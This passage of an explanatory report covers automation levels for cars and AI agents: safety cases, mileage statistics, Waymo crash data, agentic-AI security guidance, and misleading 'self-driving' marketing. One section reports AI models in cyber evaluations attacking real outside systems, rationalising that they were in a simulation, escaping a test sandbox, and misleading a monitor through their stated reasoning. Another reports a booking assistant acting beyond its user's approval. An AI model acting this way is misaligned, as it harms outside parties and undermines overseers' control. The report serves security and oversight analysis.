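The sharpest disagreement was over who should check the safety case. The Alliance asked whether a manufacturer's own staff could act as independent reviewers if they worked separately from the designers, and who would be responsible if a reviewer approved a system that later proved dangerous. It opposed government review before sale, saying NHTSA lacks both the legal power and the technical capacity to do it. Consumer Reports and the AAMVA (2026), an association of the state officials who license drivers and register vehicles, wanted review by outsiders. The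 AAMVA also wanted public summaries of each safety case.

The carmakers are right about NHTSA's current powers, but that is a reason to build the capacity or let qualified outsiders do the work, because otherwise the public has little to rely on beyond the manufacturer's own claims.

NHTSA hasn't answered the comments one by one. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), published in July, reports that in March the agency began work on its own performance requirements for automated driving, which by law must be objective. The Alliance had asked for such requirements, but nobody has yet published a figure for how safe automated driving must be.

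### How many miles without a death

An alternative to these arguments is to let the cars drive and count the deaths. This takes a very large number of miles, because human drivers cause few deaths per mile and the cars must be shown to cause fewer.

If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile and deaths occur independently, the chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5 percent when rn = ln 20, which is about 3. So if a fleet drives n miles without a death, we can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below 3/n. The same rule applied to the 3,000 sensor tests.

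Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation famous in 2016. They used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and found that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

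The American rate has changed since then, but not enough to alter the conclusion. NHTSA's early estimates were 1.20 for 2024 and 1.06 for the first half of 2025. What matters more is whether anybody dies:

| Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no deaths | With one | With two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 (2013) | 275 million | 435 million | 578 million |
| 1.20 (2024) | 250 million | 395 million | 525 million |
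| 1.06 (first half of 2025) | 283 million | 448 million | 594 million |

These figures compare the fleet with all human drivers, including drunk drivers, who are involved in roughly 30 percent of American road deaths. Removing those deaths gives a crude approximation of the UN's careful driver. It lowers the 2013 rate to about 0.76 and raises the first figure in the table from 275 to about 390 million miles.

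RAND concluded that test driving alone couldn't show that the cars were safe before they went on sale. That is still true for a new company, but a large fleet can now collect the miles quickly. In February 2026, Waymo reported driving four million miles a week, and at that rate 275 million miles take about 69 weeks. Waymo had already driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025, so it should pass 275 million before the end of 2026.

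Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. That September, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and was then fatally struck by a different car. Neither crash suggests that the Waymo drove badly, but leaving out crashes that were someone else's fault would make the comparison with human drivers unfair, because the human figures include them.

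Counting every fatal crash that involved a Waymo and comparing the result with the national death rate is unfair to Waymo. The national rate divides deaths by the miles driven by all vehicles, so a fatal crash between two cars counts once against the miles of both, while a study of one fleet counts the whole crash against that fleet's miles alone. A fair comparison counts the vehicles involved in fatal crashes for both Waymo and human drivers, which raises the human figure by about half.

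The mileage calculation also assumes that the software and the roads stay the same. Waymo updates its software and has added cities and motorways, so some of its early miles were driven with older software on easier roads than it uses now. The company has to argue that each update left the car at least as safe as before. That argument belongs in a safety case, which mileage can support but not replace.

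### What driverless crash data show

Crashes that injure people are far more common than fatal crashes, so they provide useful evidence much sooner. In a 2025 article in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with human driving in the same areas. They took the human figures from police crash reports, gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and corrected for minor crashes that people don't report.

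Waymo's cars were in 85 percent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse. The 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 39 to 99 percent, because there were so few of these crashes. Waymo itself reported a reduction of around 90 percent after 127 million miles.

This is good evidence that the service was safer than ordinary human driving on those streets. The paper was written by people with an obvious interest in the result, but it uses crashes that the company must report to NHTSA, so outsiders can check much of the count. The result doesn't carry over to another company's cars, or to snow. It also doesn't establish a lower death rate, since a system could avoid most injuries and still make a rare mistake that kills.

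Raw crash counts are much less informative. From mid-June to the end of 2025, companies reported to NHTSA 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. These counts don't show that Level 2 is more dangerous, because far more cars have it and the reports don't include miles driven. Consumer Reports asked for companies to report those miles too. The totals also can't be compared with earlier ones, because in June 2025 NHTSA changed which crashes companies have to report.

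The reports are more useful for finding particular faults. By July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. Some faults don't appear in crash figures. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, which a careful driver would not do. No child had been hurt, so the fault had not raised the injury rate.

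## Securing a system that acts without approval

Security guidance pays little attention to autonomy levels and concentrates on what an agent can access, how far damage could spread, and whether anyone could undo it. An autonomy level doesn't show, for example, whether a coding agent works in a sealed copy of a project or in its developer's own account.

The fullest official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with two agencies from the United States and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They published it at the start of May 2026.

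The agencies describe agentic AI as one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret their surroundings, make decisions and act. They say these systems are "intended to operate without continuous human intervention", and that some can create other agents to do parts of a job. This description covers both an agent that asks for approval before every payment and one that never asks. The guidance doesn't define full autonomy or list any levels, so a vendor can't cite it to show that a product is fully autonomous.

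The agencies sort the risks into five groups:

| Risk group | What goes wrong | One of the agencies' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job needs | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings, not just those of the person asking |
| Design and configuration | People set the system up insecurely | The system checks an agent's permissions at start-up and never again |
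| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted | An agent told to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structure | Trouble spreads between connected agents and tools | One agent invents a fact and the others treat it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out why something happened | Several agents make a wrong payment between them, and each has only part of the record |

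Only the behaviour group is mainly about an agent's own choices. People create most of the other risks when they decide what to connect and whom to trust, so even an agent that follows instructions can be dangerous. In another of the agencies' examples, an organisation lets an agent install software patches and gives it write access to nearly everything. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, and asking the insider for approval first wouldn't have helped.

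The strictest advice in the guidance is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This makes more sense as a rule about where to start than as a permanent limit, because the guidance also contains controls for high-stakes actions. A permanent limit would rule out an agent that approves payments. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since eliminating an unnecessary form may be safer than having an agent fill it in. In a notice of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope.

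### Identity, access, approval and testing

The agencies want every agent to have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys, and an entry in a register of trusted agents. Other systems should refuse any agent that isn't on the register. If an agent deletes a database while using an employee's account, the logs will record the deletion under the employee's name, and investigators may waste days on the wrong suspect.

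Least privilege, the rule that a system gets only the access its task needs, limits what an agent can do under that identity. The agencies recommend issuing credentials that expire when the job ends, checking the agent's permissions at each request, and preventing agents from changing their own permissions. A coding agent fixing a bug, for example, might get write access to one project for an hour and no access to customer records.

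The agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval, because the agent might classify deleting a database table as routine. They also want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance and to review any request to delete logs before it proceeds.

For moderate stakes, the guidance accepts approval by several agents. This is one of its weaker recommendations, because agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake, such as accepting a false invoice. The guidance itself warns that agents can trust each other too readily.

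The six agencies say organisations should then increase an agent's independence in stages and reduce it again after failures. Unlike Utah's acne pilot, they give no figures for when to move to the next stage, so each organisation has to decide what evidence justifies the move.

The agencies also recommend testing agents at "different levels of autonomy", again without listing any, and with different tools, models and access. A team could test a coding agent with approval required for every command, then only for deletions, then not at all. It could then repeat the tests with web access, which exposes the agent to instructions hidden in web pages. The agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so good results are not conclusive.

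### A procurement agent, one action at a time

The guidance includes a scenario in which an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's access, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the actions come from a trusted agent. NSA (2026), one of the American agencies involved, described the general problem as over-privileged agents amplifying "the impact of a single compromise".

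The agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they don't classify the actions in this scenario. The table shows one way to do so, with invented spending limits. It leaves out likelihood because once an attacker controls the agent, any action it can take becomes likely.

| Action | Worst outcome | Can anyone undo it? | Required approval |
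|---|---|---|---|
| Read a contract | A competitor learns the organisation's prices | No | None, but the agent can open only the contract for the current purchase |
| Draft an email | A misleading draft | Yes | None |
| Send an email to a supplier | The organisation reveals a secret or seems to accept a bad offer | No | None for standard wording sent to listed addresses; otherwise a person |
| Order goods for up to $500 from a listed supplier | Unwanted goods | Usually, by cancelling or returning them | None, up to $2,000 a day |
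| Change a contract | The organisation owes money on bad terms | Only if the supplier agrees | A person, each time |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Later payments go to a thief | The details, yes; the payments, often not | A person who has phoned the supplier |
| Approve a payment | The money is gone | Often not | A person, each time |
| Delete a log | Nobody can trace a fraud | Only from a separate copy | Not available to the agent |
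| Give itself more access | Any of the above | The access, yes; what the agent did with it, perhaps not | Not available to the agent |

The assessor has to consider an action's consequences as well as the action itself. For example, anyone can correct a changed bank account number in seconds, but that doesn't recover payments already sent to the wrong account.

The daily limit is as important as the limit on each order. Without it, an attacker could spend $99,800 overnight by placing 200 orders of $499, none of which would need approval. The ordering system has to enforce both limits, because an attacker who controls the agent can make it ignore its instructions. For the same reason, the person approving a payment should see the amount and account number from the finance system, not the agent's summary of them.

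Requiring approval to read contracts would do little to prevent a leak, even though a leak can't be undone, because a theft looks the same as ordinary work. Limiting which contracts the system can read protects them better. With the controls in the table, an attacker could still read one contract, send standard emails and order $2,000 of goods a day. The organisation could survive that nuisance, and would have a fair chance of noticing the orders when the goods arrived.

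A table like this covers only the actions somebody thought of. On 11 August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list, which the user hadn't approved and the assistant couldn't reverse. Booking a gym class seems like the kind of low-risk task that the agencies recommend, but it affected a customer who had never agreed to take part. A safer set-up refuses any action that isn't in the table. The gym also needed to secure its booking system, because it couldn't control the settings of its customers' assistants.

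### Does approval defeat the purpose of an agent?

Organisations buy agents to save staff time, but an agent that asks for approval of every action saves very little. Constant requests also cause consent fatigue, which makes each approval a less reliable check. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, a companion to the May guidance, lists a similar problem, "oversight fatigue", among the risks of using AI.

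Neither document recommends that a person approve every action. The companion guidance would let AI act alone where its actions are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Suppose the procurement agent takes 400 actions a day, 15 of which need approval, and each approval takes two minutes. A person could approve those 15 in half an hour, but approving all 400 would take more than 13 hours. The person is also more likely to spot a false invoice among 15 requests than among 400.

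The objection is harder to answer when waiting is dangerous. An attack on a computer network can spread in minutes, and the person who could approve a response may be asleep. Preapproval partly solves this by having people make the judgement earlier, as a warship's crew does with its missile defences. A security team could decide in advance that software may disconnect any infected laptop at 3 am, since someone can reconnect it in the morning, but that wiping the laptop would still need a person's approval.

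Being reversible isn't enough to justify preapproving an action, though. Staff can reconnect a hospital's medication server as easily as a laptop, but patients might miss doses while it is offline. The team also has to consider how much harm an action could do before someone reverses it. If most of an agent's actions are high-impact and can't wait, requiring approval defeats the purpose of using an agent. The agencies would then advise against using one for that job, and the organisation would have to give up the speed it wanted.

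### AI models that entered real systems during tests

In 2026, AI models being tested for hacking ability entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission and without an attacker directing them. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases, and a longer Anthropic assessment in September added a fourth.

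The testers had asked the models to find hidden information in a fictional organisation's systems and told them they had no internet access. In fact, a configuration mistake had left the internet open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. In each run, one model worked alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

One model identified the company it was attacking as real but treated it as part of the exercise, because the company's name matched the fictional target's and the model could reach it from the test network. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so a clear statement of which systems it was allowed to attack would probably have helped.

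Another model, Claude Mythos 5, kept reasoning that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. In reruns, it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on operational failure. By September, it also blamed the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and for pursuing the task recklessly.

Anthropic believes that closing the internet connection would have prevented these four incidents, but a sealed environment can also fail. The July notice from the Australian Signals Directorate came after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then accessed systems at Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers.

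According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its testing partners to check that the environment is isolated before every evaluation, state what is out of bounds, and run a monitor that can end the test. It also wants boundaries phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if someone has left a connection open. In that case, a statement such as "You do not have internet access" would be false and would give the model a reason to think that whatever it finds is simulated.

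An agent's explanation of its actions can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions when the model's reasoning was included and about half when it was removed. A person who approves payments after reading an agent's explanation could make the same mistake.

These cases are weak evidence about ordinary office agents, since the models were told to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards. Most of the evidence also comes from the company that made the models, although the evaluation group METR has agreed to investigate independently. The cases are better evidence that access matters more than level of autonomy, since the same models could not have entered outside systems from a properly sealed test.

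In October, NIST and two American security agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test such agents. One is to design security assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit flaws and configuration mistakes. The document also defines a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. Instructions from an attacker count as instructions, so the procurement fraud wouldn't be a control incident, but the gym booking might be. An organisation that records only control incidents would therefore miss agents that attackers have hijacked.

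### How other security documents treat autonomy

NIST plans to use "overlays" to adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to agents. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adjusts them for a particular kind of system. An overlay for agents might, for example, set how often an organisation must review the agents' permissions. NIST stresses that using the overlays is optional.

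In early December 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposals, and it offered an outline only for predictive AI. A vendor that claims to follow NIST's agent overlay is therefore citing a document that NIST hasn't published. The title uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, because an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write it instead of "artificial intelligence". A separate draft from NIST (2026), which classifies attacks on agents, is open for comment until 18 December.

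OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free advice on software security, comes closest to treating autonomy as a fault. Its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models includes "excessive agency", which can come from unnecessary functions, unnecessary permissions or too much autonomy. An assistant that only needs to summarise email has an unnecessary function if it can also send email, and too much autonomy if it sends important messages without anyone's confirmation. Separating these causes helps an assessor because they have different remedies. Removing the "send" function, for example, fixes the email assistant without any approval step. OWASP's list for agents, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, adds a principle of "least agency", under which developers should avoid giving an agent autonomy that its job doesn't require.

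In December 2025, American and Australian agencies and their partners published principles for using AI in industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and turbines. The principles are more cautious than the agent guidance about what to hand over to AI. They warn against letting large language models make safety decisions and call for plants to keep working safely if the AI fails. Far fewer actions can be preapproved as reversible in a plant than in an office, because a chemical spill in a river can't be undone the way a deleted file can be restored from a backup.

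Vehicle security rules have legal force in many countries. UN Regulation No. 155, in force since 2021, requires a manufacturer to have a system for managing cybersecurity risks and to show that it has dealt with those risks in each type of vehicle. ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard from the same year, gives an engineering method for doing this. Engineers identify possible attacks, then rate each one's feasibility and the damage it could do to safety, finances, operation and privacy.

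Neither document bases its general requirements on the level of automation. The original text of Regulation 155 used Level 3 as a threshold only for certain light vehicles. An ordinary car with a driver and a driverless taxi therefore go through much the same process, but the results may be worse for the taxi because it has no driver to brake if an attacker sends it a false command.

The vehicle rules suit a product whose parts the maker knows in advance. They are a poorer model for an AI agent, since its user may later connect a tool that no engineer has analysed. But Regulation 155 also covers threats to the servers that support a vehicle. A driverless taxi company has to consider attacks on its remote assistance office, because an attacker posing as an assistant could give the taxi bad advice without hacking the car.

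## Stating the level to users and the public

A company can classify its taxi correctly and still mislead its passengers. "Level 4" is accurate for the driverless taxi, but a passenger who hasn't read J3016 can't tell from the label that the car stays inside one city and doesn't run in heavy snow. Some passengers will read it as a score of four out of five. "Fully automated vehicle" is also accurate under EU law, but it sounds like a car that can go anywhere.

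Research on public opinion shows that a level number conveys little by itself. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, has asked drivers about the levels every year since 2019. It first shows them a video explaining the levels, which people who see an advertisement may not have watched, and excludes from its analysis anyone who still reports little understanding. Even so, the foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) acknowledges that its definitions may not reflect how drivers think about the technology in daily life.

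An incomplete description is more dangerous when the reader has a task to perform. "Drives itself in traffic jams" is true of the Level 3 feature, but a driver who reads only that might go to sleep instead of staying ready to take over.

### Rewriting a "fully autonomous" claim

A sound statement names the function, the document and its edition, the operating conditions, what people still have to do, and what happens on failure. Suppose the taxi company advertises "fully autonomous taxis that take you anywhere in the city, with no human involved". The first two words name no document, "anywhere in the city" ignores the snow rule, and "no human involved" is false because the cars ask office staff for advice. The company could write this instead:

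> Our taxis do all the driving on every trip. They are designed for Level 4 driving automation, as defined in SAE J3016 (April 2021 edition). They run only inside the area on the app's map, and not in heavy snow. You choose the destination and fasten your seat belt. You never have to drive or watch the road. On about one trip in 50, the car sends our staff a request for advice and may wait for their answer. Staff don't watch the car between requests and can't steer it. If a part fails or heavy snow begins, the car pulls over by itself. Please stay in your seat until our staff speak to you.

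The new version leaves out "autonomous", a term J3016 advises against, without losing any information. It gives the standard's edition because the definitions can change between editions. It covers the staff's duties as well as the passenger's. An assessor could check nearly every sentence against the car's design, the company's records or the staff instructions, which nobody could do with the original.

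A hundred-word statement is too long for a car door, so the company also needs a short version. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* is a good pattern because it starts with the person's job. It describes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride". A short version can leave out details as long as the full statement doesn't contradict it, as in "Drives itself in the city, except in heavy snow".

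### What drivers infer from a name

Many people learn a system's name before anything else about it, and some learn nothing more. In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, ran a national telephone survey of 2,005 drivers to test what names alone suggest to them (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). The survey covered five Level 2 systems: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. Each driver heard two of the names, chosen at random, without the brand or any description. The interviewers then asked whether it would be safe to do various things while the system was on, such as taking both hands off the wheel, texting, reading a book or having a nap.

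According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48 percent of respondents asked about the name Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using the system, compared with 33 percent or fewer for each of the other names. Six percent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3 percent for the others. Roughly 800 people answered about each name, so a gap of 15 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

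The names also led people to underestimate what a system could do. InsideEVs' *IIHS* puts the hands-off figure for Super Cruise at 27 percent, although General Motors designed that system for hands-free use on certain roads, with a camera that checks whether the driver is looking ahead.

Drivers' answers in an interview may differ from their behaviour in a car. *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2020) describes an experiment that measured both. The researchers trained 90 drivers to use the same Super Cruise system under one of two invented names. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from material that emphasised the system's capabilities and convenience. The other half learned about "DriveAssist" from material that emphasised the system's limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions were accurate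 and included the important safety information.

The AutonoDrive group was more likely to believe that the car would detect a construction worker standing in the road, although all the material explicitly said it wouldn't. On a 31-mile motorway drive, its members kept their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals for longer. They were also more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly switched off. Many of the differences in belief lasted through the drive, and some grew.

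This is the best evidence that an accurate statement can mislead. The researchers changed the name and the emphasis together, so the study can't isolate the effect of the name. Participants did partly blame the name, however. ITS Digest reports that 42 percent of the AutonoDrive group thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11 percent of the DriveAssist group.

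More recent studies have asked owners about their own cars. In *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), 1,260 American owners of Tesla, General Motors, Ford and Nissan vehicles answered questions about the Level 2 systems they used regularly. Many owners of systems that require hands on the wheel thought they could drive hands-free for extended periods, while some owners of hands-free systems thought they couldn't. The survey excluded nearly 1,500 people who couldn't find basic information on a picture of the dashboard, so misunderstanding may be worse among owners in general.

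Owners can also be wrong about whether their car has a feature. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 Americans whose cars came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. About 17 percent said their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29 percent said it lacked lane keeping. Among owners who doubted their answer, those who were right were more likely than those who were wrong to blame confusing names. Neither of these owner surveys compared one name with another, so the evidence that "Autopilot" in particular misleads people still comes largely from the 2018 survey.

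### Do manuals and warnings correct the name?

Tesla responded to the IIHS that the survey didn't represent Tesla owners and that the company gives drivers clear instructions. Digital Trends reported that Tesla's own research told "a completely different story". Earlier, when a German authority objected to the name Autopilot, Tesla said that drivers had to confirm a warning before switching the feature on, according to SiliconANGLE. It also compared Autopilot to the system in an aeroplane, which reduces the pilot's workload without replacing the pilot. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports that Tesla later emailed drivers before their first use of the Full Self-Driving test version, telling them to keep their hands on the wheel and avoid complacency.

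Part of this defence is sound. People who had only heard a name over the phone knew less than an owner who has clicked through a warning. Mohammad and colleagues found that owners who were both confident and right about their car's features often said they had used them, heard a dealer explain them or read the manual. The comparison with aircraft is also accurate, although pilots train for years and a car buyer may get ten minutes of instruction at the dealership.

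But this defence depends on instructions being able to undo the impression that a name creates, and the evidence that they can is weak. Many people in the AutonoDrive group still believed the car would detect the construction worker after reading that it wouldn't. Many owners in Mueller's survey had the hands-on rule wrong even though they used their systems regularly. IIHS's president, David Harkey, noted that Tesla's manual clearly called Autopilot's steering a "hands-on feature" but that the message "clearly hasn't reached everybody".

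"Self-driving" is harder to defend than "Autopilot" because its meaning is more settled. Smith (2025), in *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, documents a broad consensus among regulators and developers, including Tesla, that the term fits only a system whose user doesn't need to pay attention. The name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" at least puts the correction where every buyer will see it, but "Supervised" contradicts "Full Self-Driving".

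### California's case against Tesla

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses carmakers and dealers, so it can punish misleading advertising by suspending a licence. The DMV's case against Tesla covered marketing from May 2021 onward that used the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The marketing also described a system "designed to be able to" make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

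That phrase describes what the designers intended, but customers were buying a Level 2 feature that they had to supervise. An advertisement that describes a future product has to make that clear.

After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative judge found that Tesla had broken state law. The judge described Tesla's naming as part of "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026) and proposed suspending its manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December, the California DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty, giving Tesla 60 days to act on "Autopilot". On 17 February 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using the term in its California marketing and would keep both licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full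 Self-Driving".

Tesla complied and then sued the DMV. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) reported the lawsuit on 26 February. According to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, the company told the court that the ruling baselessly portrayed it as a fraud. Anyone relying on the DMV's decision should first check the status of that case. In a separate case, buyers are suing over Tesla's promises about self-driving. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports Tesla's argument that they can't sue as a group because nothing proves they all saw the statement on its website.

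Results in Germany have also been mixed. In 2020, a German court barred Tesla from advertising with phrases such as "full potential for autonomous driving", according to DW's *German court bans Tesla self-driving car adverts* (2020). Tesla reportedly won the case two years later (Loveday, *Tesla Reportedly Wins Autopilot & FSD Marketing Lawsuit In Germany*, 2022).

Negotiation then led to a name change that the lawsuit hadn't achieved. Dutch regulators approved a restricted version of the system in April 2026 and stressed that a car with it "is not self-driving", as Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports. In October Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading, and Tesla now sells the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving". Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*,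 found that little else on the German web page had changed. The page still advertised that the system would drive the customer "almost anywhere" under active supervision, and ended with a section called "The future is autonomous". The AAA experiment varied emphasis as well as the name, so a new name with mostly the same marketing may correct only part of the problem.

### Marketing rules in Britain and China

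Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates two marketing offences. Ministers can reserve certain words for authorised self-driving vehicles, and a business that uses one to promote any other vehicle's driving technology to users commits the first offence. In 2025 the government proposed reserving terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless". The second offence covers communications likely to confuse users about whether an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, even if they contain no reserved word. A video of a driver reading a newspaper behind the wheel of a Level 2 car could be enough.

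Both offences depend on which vehicles are authorised, and the authorisation scheme isn't running yet. Advertisers should therefore check which provisions are in force and which words ministers have listed.

China acted faster. In March 2025, a Xiaomi car crashed seconds after its driver had taken over from the assistance system, killing three people. The following month, Reuters reported that the industry ministry had told nearly 60 representatives of the car industry not to use "autonomous driving" or "smart driving" in advertisements for driver assistance. A ban on particular words is easy to enforce, but a company can get around it with a new word or a picture that implies the same thing. The second British offence deals with that better, but it leaves advertisers less sure what they may say.

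Chinese buyers can also sue. A Beijing court has held a first hearing in a consumer's case over Tesla's Full Self-Driving, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Facing China Lawsuit Over FSD Feature* (2026).

### When to revise the statement

A statement needs revising whenever one of its sentences stops being true, and that can happen without any change of level:

| Change | Example | Does the level change? | What to rewrite |
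|---|---|---|---|
| Software update | The motorway assistant no longer needs the driver to watch the road | Yes, from SAE Level 2 to at least Level 3 | Level, driver's duty and what happens if the driver doesn't respond |
| Wider operating area | The taxi starts serving a second city | No, it stays at Level 4 | Operating conditions |
| Removal of a supervisor | The test driver leaves the prototype taxi | No, J3016 already had it at Level 4 | Who is watching and who acts after a failure |
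| New permission | The coding agent, running without approvals, gains access to customer records | No, it stays at L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale | What the agent can reach and which actions wait for consent |

A company that revises its statement only when the system gets a new level would miss three of these four changes. Tesla's gradual removal of safety monitors in Austin showed that the third matters most to the public, because it can make an accurate statement outdated within a day.

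Each change should also prompt a new classification, even if the level turns out to be the same. A second city may have tram tracks that the first lacked, so the company has to confirm that the taxi can still perform its own fallback there. Changes that restrict what a system may do count as well. If the company bars its taxis from motorways after a crash, a passenger heading for the airport needs to know.

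UN Regulation No. 156 already requires vehicle manufacturers to assess whether a software update affects anything that the type approval covers, and to go back to the approval authority if it does. In 2025, China's ministry also told carmakers not to send driver-assistance updates to customers' cars without approval. Changes to an AI agent usually need no such approval, so the simplest safeguard is to generate the statement of its autonomy level from its current settings and display it whenever someone changes them.

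When an update changes what the driver must do, the car should present the new duty before the updated feature first switches on. A revised statement on a website won't reach a driver who learned the old rules two years ago. The notice should be most prominent when the update gives the driver more to do, because a driver used to looking away has no reason to suspect that the rule has changed.
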